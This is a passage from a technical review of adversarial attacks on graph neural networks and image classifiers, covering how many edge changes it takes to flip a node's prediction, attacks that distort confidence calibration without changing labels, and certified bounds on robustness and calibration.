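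Masked cross-entropy has both properties when there are two classes. In practice, the best loss also depended on the search method. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a GCN on Cora ML after an attacker changed 10% of the edges. Its accuracy without an attack was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy search | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
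| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

With greedy search, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, compared with 9.1 for ordinary cross-entropy. With PGD, it was slightly less effective than ordinary cross-entropy. PGD gives each possible edge change a weight between 0 and 1, and after each step it lowers all the weights to stay within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy stops raising the weights of the changes that flipped it, so those weights shrink and the node moves back across the decision boundary.

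The tanh margin prevents this by continuing to push nodes that are only just misclassified. It breaks the first property, so Geisler and colleagues relaxed their conditions to require that the reward be largest near the boundary on both sides and that the loss level off for confident mistakes. With PGD, the tanh margin reduced the GCN's accuracy by 16.5 points, about 1.5 times the reduction with cross-entropy. For larger budgets, a loss that emphasizes confident nodes more can be slightly better, as it was on a citation graph of 169,000 papers when the attacker could change more than 7.5% of the edges.

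The tanh margin is sensitive to the scale of the logits, unlike Nettack's objective. If the logits were ten times larger, a node's margin of 2 would become 20, where tanh is practically flat. This may be less of a problem for GNNs than for image classifiers, since GNNs tend to be underconfident and their logits are relatively small.

### How many edges it takes to remove a margin

The assumption that the number of edges depends only on the margin fails even for plain averaging, as the nodes with four and 40 neighbours in the first section showed. A formula gives the number needed in general. Suppose a two-class node has d neighbours and a logit margin of m. An attacker connects it to k hostile neighbours, each of which contributes −c to the average. The new margin is

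(dm − ck) / (d + k),

which is negative once k exceeds dm/c. If m = 2 and c = 4, the attacker needs more than d/2 new edges:

| Neighbours | Logit margin | Confidence | Edges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.88 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 4 |

The first two nodes have the same confidence, but the second takes eight times as many edges to flip. The third is much less confident than the first but takes twice as many edges, so an attacker who starts with the least confident node would not be starting with the easiest one to flip. The formula may also explain why Nettack rarely failed. With a budget of d + 2 edges, the attacker can flip any node whose margin is at most c.

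The effect of the number of neighbours depends on how the network combines them. A plain sum is not divided by anything, so the attacker needs more than m/c edges whatever the value of d. A GCN divides by the square root of the number of neighbours, counting the node itself, and the number of edges needed grows with that square root. A network that used the median would change its prediction only when the hostile neighbours outnumbered the original ones. These are the numbers of edges needed for a margin of 2 and hostile contributions of −4, in a single layer:

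| Method | d = 3 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum divided by √d, as in a GCN | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 16 |
| Median | 4 | 31 |

(For the GCN, d includes the node itself.)

Geisler and colleagues use a smooth version of the median as a defence. When one of their attacks for large graphs changed 10% of the edges on Cora ML, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 82.7% to 64.5%, while that of one of the median-based networks fell from 82.1% to 77.0%. However, the changes were designed for the ordinary GCN, and they warn that attacks adapted to the defence are a more important test.

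The assumption can still be good enough for a small budget. Geisler and colleagues report that, for a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins needs exactly one edge change. That group has about 640 nodes, while a budget of 1% of the graph's edges allows only about 80 changes. An attacker with that budget can therefore choose any nodes in the group, regardless of how many neighbours they have.

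For the other nodes, a budget proportional to the number of neighbours is more informative. Geisler and colleagues also attacked individual nodes, chosen much as in the Nettack tests. On Cora ML, they flipped 38% of the targets with a budget equal to a quarter of the node's neighbours, 65% with half, and 96% with the full number. On the graph of 169,000 papers, a quarter was enough to flip 92%. The number of neighbours therefore does not determine how many edges an attack needs either, and the relationship varies between graphs.

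### Testing confidence against edges needed

*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. Its attack, MiBTack, looks for the fewest edge changes that make a node's prediction wrong. It uses PGD to find the best changes within a budget, then lowers the budget if the attack succeeded and raises it if it failed. The attacker may change only the target node's edges, and the GNN is not retrained.

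MiBTack made a GCN misclassify all 250 random test nodes on each graph, changing an average of 1.3 edges per target node on Cora, 1.4 on Pubmed, 1.8 on Citeseer and 7.8 on Polblogs. Polblogs is much denser than the citation networks, with about 27 neighbours per node. These averages are upper bounds on the number of changes required, since a better search might find smaller attacks. A greedy version of MiBTack needed 17% more edges on Cora.

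Within Cora and Citeseer, nodes with more neighbours tended to need more edges to attack, but many needed fewer than half as many edges as they had neighbours. Zhang and colleagues sorted nodes by the number of edges needed and split them into ten equal groups. Average confidence and accuracy both rose from the group that was easiest to attack to the hardest. Confidence was above accuracy in the groups that were easily attacked and below it in the others. They suggest that GNNs may have a turning point between overconfidence and underconfidence.

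This definition of the number of edges could produce the turning point by itself. A node that the GNN already misclassifies needs no edge changes, so sorting would put all the wrong predictions in the lowest groups. Accuracy would be 0% there and 100% in the groups with only correct predictions. Since confidence is between those values, the GNN would appear overconfident in the first groups and underconfident in the rest, however well calibrated it was. Counting the edges needed to change the *predicted* class, right or wrong, would avoid this.

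The group averages also don't show how well confidence predicts the number of edges for a single node. On Cora, where the average is 1.3, most nodes must need a similar number of edges, so a split into ten equal groups would separate many tied nodes arbitrarily. A better test would compare nodes with the same number of neighbours and the same predicted class.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce, and no large study seems to have made this comparison. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "confidence-based decision surface" to measure how sensitive a model is to changes in the graph, not how many edge changes each node can withstand. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies attacks that keep the predicted class. It estimates whether an edge change will alter a node's predicted class by adding the predicted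 change in the probability margin to the current margin, so the estimate depends on the margin's slope as well as its size.

### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate proves that a node is safe by showing that its margin stays positive in every graph the attacker is allowed to create. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) limits which edges the attacker may change, how many in total, and how many at each node. The paper's program searches for an allowed graph in which another class's logit is at least as large as the predicted class's, and certifies the node if there is none.

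If the attacker in the averaging example can only add hostile neighbours, the node with three neighbours is certified for one change. The first addition reduces its margin from 2 to 0.5, and a second makes it negative. The node with 30 neighbours and the same initial margin is certified for 14 changes, since 15 additions produce a tie.

Real GNNs are much harder to check, because a change can affect the target through several layers and the effects of different changes interact. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, show that the problem is NP-complete and say that verification only works for very small GNNs, with about three layers. Their method starts with all the changeable edges undecided and computes bounds on the logits. If the bounds don't settle whether the prediction can change, it picks an undecided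 edge and considers the graph with and without it, so in the worst case each undecided edge doubles the work.

The share of nodes that a certificate covers depends on the GNN, the graph and the permitted changes. Successful attacks set an upper limit on this share. In Geisler and colleagues' Cora ML example, one edge change flips the predictions for 22.9% of the nodes, so no valid certificate against that attacker could cover more than 77.1% of them, even with a budget of one edge. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) introduced the first certificates for GNNs against edge changes, along with a training method that increased the number of certified nodes and improved accuracy. But a 2026 survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still describes certified methods as covering only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

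Certifying each node separately can also be too pessimistic about the whole graph. Suppose an attacker can change one edge, and ten nodes in distant parts of the graph can each be flipped by a different change. None of the ten can be certified alone, but the attacker can flip only one of them, so the other nine keep their predicted classes. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) accounts for this by requiring the attacker to choose one altered graph for all the nodes.

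Other certificates replace the logit margin with a margin in votes. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) adapts randomised smoothing to edges and works with any GNN. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs, classifies the node in each, and takes a majority vote. An edge change can alter at most one vote. If a class wins by 40 votes to 20, each change reduces its lead by at most two, so nine changes can't overturn the result. This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the smoothing guarantee relies on random samples.

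More subgraphs mean more votes and potentially a larger certified budget, but each subgraph has fewer edges. If the 7,981 edges of Cora-ML were divided among 60 subgraphs, each would have about 133 edges, which could connect at most a tenth of the nodes. The classifier would have to label the other nodes using only their own features.

A network that ignores edges is an important baseline because edge changes cannot affect it. Its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy however many edges an attacker changes. On a graph of 2.4 million products, that accuracy is roughly 60%, and Geisler and colleagues reduced a GNN to the same level by changing about 2% of the edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compares this baseline with PGNNCert, a voting method from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*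 (2025) that protects against changes made before training. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was lower than the baseline's. The 2026 paper's own method, which uses link prediction to estimate which nodes are likely to be connected, improved on the baseline.

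## Attacks that change the score and keep the label

An attacker can do damage by moving an input closer to the decision boundary or further from it, which changes the confidence but keeps the predicted class.

### Why clean tests and accuracy checks miss the attack

A classifier that is calibrated on one collection of inputs may not be calibrated on altered versions of them. The exactly calibrated Gaussian classifier with 10,000 coordinates gives a confidence of 0.9997 at the mean of the first class. Subtracting 0.019 from every coordinate lowers the confidence to 0.60 without changing the predicted class. No test on unaltered inputs would measure how easily the score can be changed.

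These attacks leave accuracy unchanged because every prediction keeps its class, so monitoring accuracy doesn't detect them. They do harm when decisions depend on the scores. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) describe a lender that grants loans to the applicants whose repayment its model predicts most confidently. If an attacker raises the confidence of wrong predictions and lowers that of right ones, the lender picks people who will default. A lender that monitors calibration would notice the attack, but might then have to take the model out of service. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that this could be the attacker's goal.

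### What the attacker tries to achieve

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, distinguish several aims, all with the condition that the predicted class must not change. For a classifier with K classes and accuracy q, a perfect attack would have these results:

| Aim | Confidence after the attack | ECE | Example: q = 0.84, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 1/K everywhere | q − 1/K | 0.51 |
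| Raise confidence | 1 everywhere | 1 − q | 0.16 |
| Maximise miscalibration | 1/K when right, 1 when wrong | 1 − q/K | 0.72 |

In the last row, right predictions contribute q(1 − 1/K) and wrong ones 1 − q, for a total of 1 − q/K. For this attack, the attacker must know, or guess well, which predictions are right. The other two attacks need no true labels. Obadinma and colleagues also test a version that gives each input a random target confidence, so that the scores look plausible but mean little.

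### Results on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence of right predictions and raises that of wrong ones, and takes a smaller step if the label would change. They measured how well the scores still separated right from wrong predictions. Their main metric is the error rate among the predictions a user keeps, averaged over all confidence cut-offs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose accuracy was 76.01% throughout, the results were:

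| Largest change to a pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | Average error among kept predictions | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 55.5% | 3.24 | 0.72 |

Random scores would give an average error of 24%, so even the smaller attack made the scores worse than random ones for choosing which predictions to trust. A change of 0.0005 is an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file and would disappear when the image was saved. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

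Ensembles helped mainly against the smaller attack. Ten networks together had an average error of 13.4% at a limit of 0.0005 but 51.1% at 0.005. An adversarially trained EfficientNet had an average error of 14.5% at the smaller limit, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version, but at the larger limit the two were almost equal (57.0% and 55.3%). Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, which fits their figures at the larger limit better than those at the smaller one.

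These metrics do not isolate calibration. Emde and colleagues measured ECE, using bins of equal mass, on ImageNet with an l-infinity limit of 2/255. The figures are percentages for a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower all confidences | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise all confidences | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower when right, raise when wrong | 47.23 | 11.62 |
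| Raise when right, lower when wrong | 1.06 | 7.36 |

The ordinary network was about 76% accurate, so raising every confidence to 1 would give it an ECE of about 24%, and that attack had almost reached this maximum. On the adversarially trained network, the same attack nearly eliminated the calibration error, because the network had been underconfident. Adversarial training limited the damage here, but the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE than the ordinary one before the attack.

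Obadinma and colleagues attacked networks using only the scores they returned, without gradients. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the object photographs of Caltech-101 and a set of German traffic signs, the ECEs in percent were:

| Dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Lower | Raise | Maximise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1 | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.6 | 3.5 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
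| Traffic signs | 97.2 | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 39.9 |

Raising an accurate classifier's confidence does little harm to its calibration, because most of its predictions are correct. The resulting ECEs are close to 1 − q, which is 11.9%, 3.4% and 2.8% for the three datasets.

The maximising attack fell well short of its ceiling, which is 99% on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attack steps. The objective is probably another reason, because the attack lowers confidence by shrinking the gap between the two largest scores, and this gap is already zero when both are 0.5. If every right prediction had a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one a confidence of 1, the ECE would be 56%, close to the measured 60.6%.

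Lowering a score also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence of about 0.90, lowering the confidence by at least 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it to about 0.99 took 36.5. The softmax explains at least part of the difference. With two classes, going from 0.90 to 0.78 changes the logit margin by 0.9, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4.

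Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples were less reliable against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector perfectly separated clean images from those altered by the standard query-based attack (an AUROC of 1.00). Its AUROC fell to 0.71 against attacks that only lowered confidence and to 0.52, almost chance, against attacks that only raised it. Another detector, based on the distance from typical internal representations, scored 0.90 and 0.78 on the same two attacks.

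### How corrections and defences fared

Obadinma and colleagues ran the maximising attack against classifiers with various corrections and defences. These are the ECEs of a ResNet-50, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Caltech-101, after | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
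| Spline correction | 2.0 | 68.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Adversarial training | 3.5 | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Calibration attack training (CAAT) | 4.8 | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 3.8 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 5.1 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

Temperature scaling barely helped, because a single temperature can't undo an attack that moves the scores of right and wrong predictions in opposite directions. The spline correction, which fits a smooth curve to the scores, gave the best calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images and the worst after the attack.

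CAAT trains the network on images whose confidence an attack has raised or lowered without changing the label. It was less effective than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, although it kept more accuracy on CIFAR-100 (84.2% compared with 79.0%). The ECEs of three networks from a public robustness ranking rose less, reaching 21% to 25% on CIFAR-100. But their ECEs were already 14% to 19% before the attack, and they classified only 62% to 69% of the images correctly.

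The two most effective defences adjust the output scores. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers alters them to mislead an attacker who searches by querying the network, so it may not protect against one who has the network's gradients. Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, which maps low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right and a low score is therefore suspicious.

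ECE is a poor way to judge such a defence. A system that always reported a confidence of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 would be well calibrated but useless, like the constant model in the first section, and no attack that kept the labels could change its ECE. Raising low scores moves a classifier towards this extreme, so a fair comparison would also measure how well the defended scores separate right from wrong predictions.

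### Attacks on graphs

On a graph, changing one edge can flip a node's predicted class, so it is harder to alter the score alone. *The Confidence Trap* adapts the attack to GNNs. The attacker knows the model and may change only the target node's own edges. The simple version shrinks the gap between the two largest scores, as Obadinma and colleagues' attack does, but it often stops early because the next change would flip the label. The full version moves all the scores towards equal values, avoids edges that are likely to flip the label, and compares several sequences of changes.

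These are the reported ECEs of a GCN on Cora with different corrections. DCGC reweights the graph's edges to favour informative ones.

| Correction | No attack | Simple attack, lowering | Full attack, lowering | Attack raising confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.053 |
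| GATS | Not listed | 0.054 | 0.125 | Not listed |
| DCGC | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.041 |

The simple attack hardly affected temperature scaling, but the full attack doubled its ECE. Without an attack, CaGCN had the lowest ECE of these methods, but it had one of the highest under the full attack, so using the graph to set temperatures did not protect the scores.

DCGC's ECE was lower under attack than without one, whether the attack raised or lowered confidence. The two kinds of attack can't both be correcting the same bias, so some of the difference may be noise or come from separate test runs. However, DCGC's resistance was consistent across graphs. On CoraML, PubMed and Citeseer, the full attack raised its ECE by 0.004 to 0.012, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for temperature scaling.

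### Are more accurate models more vulnerable?

*The Confidence Trap* includes a theorem that the ECE after a perfect attack increases with accuracy, and concludes that more accurate models are more vulnerable. For accuracy q and K classes, its formulas for this ECE are q − 1/K when the attack lowers confidence and ((K − 2)q + 1)/K when it raises confidence.

The first formula follows from ordinary ECE, because if every confidence is 1/K, all the predictions fall into one bin and the gap is q − 1/K. If every confidence is 1, the gap is 1 − q, which shrinks as accuracy rises, so the second formula does not follow from ordinary ECE. With seven classes, the second formula gives an ECE of 0.86 for a classifier that is always right with confidence 1, even though that classifier has no calibration error.

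The mistake is in the proof in Appendix D. The proof starts from class-wise ECE, which compares the score for each class k with the share of nodes whose true class is k. But for nodes that the GNN assigns to other classes, it counts the correct predictions instead of the nodes that belong to class k. With the right count, each error appears twice, once for the predicted class and once for the true one, so the average over the K classes is 2(1 − q)/K.

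For lowered confidence, the definition in the appendix would give the average difference between each class's share of the nodes and 1/K. This does not depend on accuracy at all. With seven equally common classes, the three calculations give:

| | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised confidence, paper's formula | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Raised confidence, ordinary ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Raised confidence, class-wise ECE | 0.06 | 0.03 |
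| Lowered confidence, paper's formula | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Lowered confidence, ordinary ECE | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Lowered confidence, class-wise ECE | 0 | 0 |

The measurements also contradict the formula for raised confidence. For Cora's seven classes, the formula predicts an ECE of 0.24 even at the accuracy of random guessing, but the highest value in the Cora results above is 0.070. Obadinma and colleagues likewise note that raising confidence does more harm to less accurate models.

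The claim therefore holds only for lowered confidence and ordinary ECE, where an accurate model has more justified confidence to lose. Even then, the theorem assumes that the attack succeeds completely and does not account for how many edge changes that takes, which could be more for an accurate model.

The reported ECEs may be class-wise. In a separate test on 100 nodes, the full attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. The same reduction across Cora's test nodes would raise a well-calibrated GNN's ordinary ECE above 0.3, but its class-wise ECE, averaged over seven classes, would be about 0.1, close to the values in the Cora table. If those values are class-wise, they are not comparable with the ECEs for image classifiers.

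### Certified confidence

A certificate can limit how far any attack within a given distance can move a score. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same noisy copies of an input as Cohen and colleagues, but average the softmax scores instead of counting votes. If the average score for a class is s and the noise has standard deviation σ, then after any change with an l2 length of at most R, the new average lies between

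Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the limits are 0.78 and 0.96.

These limits allow for the worst possible classifier with that average, which gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Real scores are usually less extreme, so Kumar and colleagues prove a second bound that uses the whole distribution of scores among the noisy copies. If half the copies score 0.8 and half score 1, the average is still 0.9, but the limits narrow to 0.86 and 0.94. In their example, every copy scores 0.55. The average then can't change however far the input moves, whereas the first bound would allow it to fall to 0.5 after the input moves only 0.06 (with σ = 0.5).

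The second bound is tight because some classifier with the same distribution of scores would reach it, but the network in use may be much more stable. In practice, the distribution comes from a finite sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. It also covers only the averaged score, not the original network's score on a single image.

### Certified calibration

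Emde and colleagues use limits on individual confidence scores to calculate how badly calibrated a whole set of predictions from a smoothed classifier could become under attack. They include only predictions whose class is certified not to change. Their version of the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. Each prediction contributes to it separately, so the score is worst when every right prediction has its lowest allowed confidence and every wrong one has its highest. Suppose 90% of predictions are right, all have confidence 0.9, and the limits are 0.78 and 0.96. The Brier score is then 0.09 without an attack and at most 0.136 with one. This bound is exact for the given limits.

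The worst-case ECE is harder to find, because errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose that 90% of predictions are right and the confidence limits, 0.81 and 0.89, lie in a single bin. Lowering confidence in the right predictions and raising it in the wrong ones gives a gap of 0.082 between accuracy and mean confidence, but lowering it in all of them gives 0.09. The attacker's best choice for one prediction therefore depends on the others in its bin, and on which bins each can reach. Emde and colleagues approximately solve an optimisation problem over both the confidences and the bins. On ImageNet, their solver found ECE values up to 0.2 higher than the alternatives they tried.

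The result is not a guarantee, because a search for the largest possible error may miss it, and the reported value can then be too low. The confidence limits can make the value too high, since a real attack may not be able to reach all of them.

Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on attacks designed to worsen either the Brier score or the calibration error. They compared these with networks that had only had ordinary adversarial training for smoothing. The table shows the lowest approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10, in percent, among networks close to the highest certified accuracy:

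| l2 limit | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Brier attacks | Calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.2 | 74–78 | 27.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.5 | 56–59 | 49.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.0 | 35–38 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

The training helped at the two larger limits, and further fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training did not help as much. The gains on ImageNet were only 1 to 2 points. Even the best network could have an ECE above 40% at a limit of 0.5, which is too high to rely on its scores under attack.

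*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a bound intended to work for any trained network without smoothing. The proposed bound on the calibration error in each confidence bin is the sum of three terms: the error on clean data, an allowance for sampling noise, and R times the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin. However, the paper measures the slope only at the original images, and the confidence may change faster nearby, so the sum is an estimate and not a proven limit. The sampling term also does not cover label changes, which are impossible while the predicted class's score stays above 0.5 but possible in lower bins.

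Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image tasks with an l2 limit of 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the calibration images, it held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers. The bound was loose, typically differing from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other three tasks, where the images differed, the bound held in only 23% to 57% of bins for a ResNet-18, depending on the attack.
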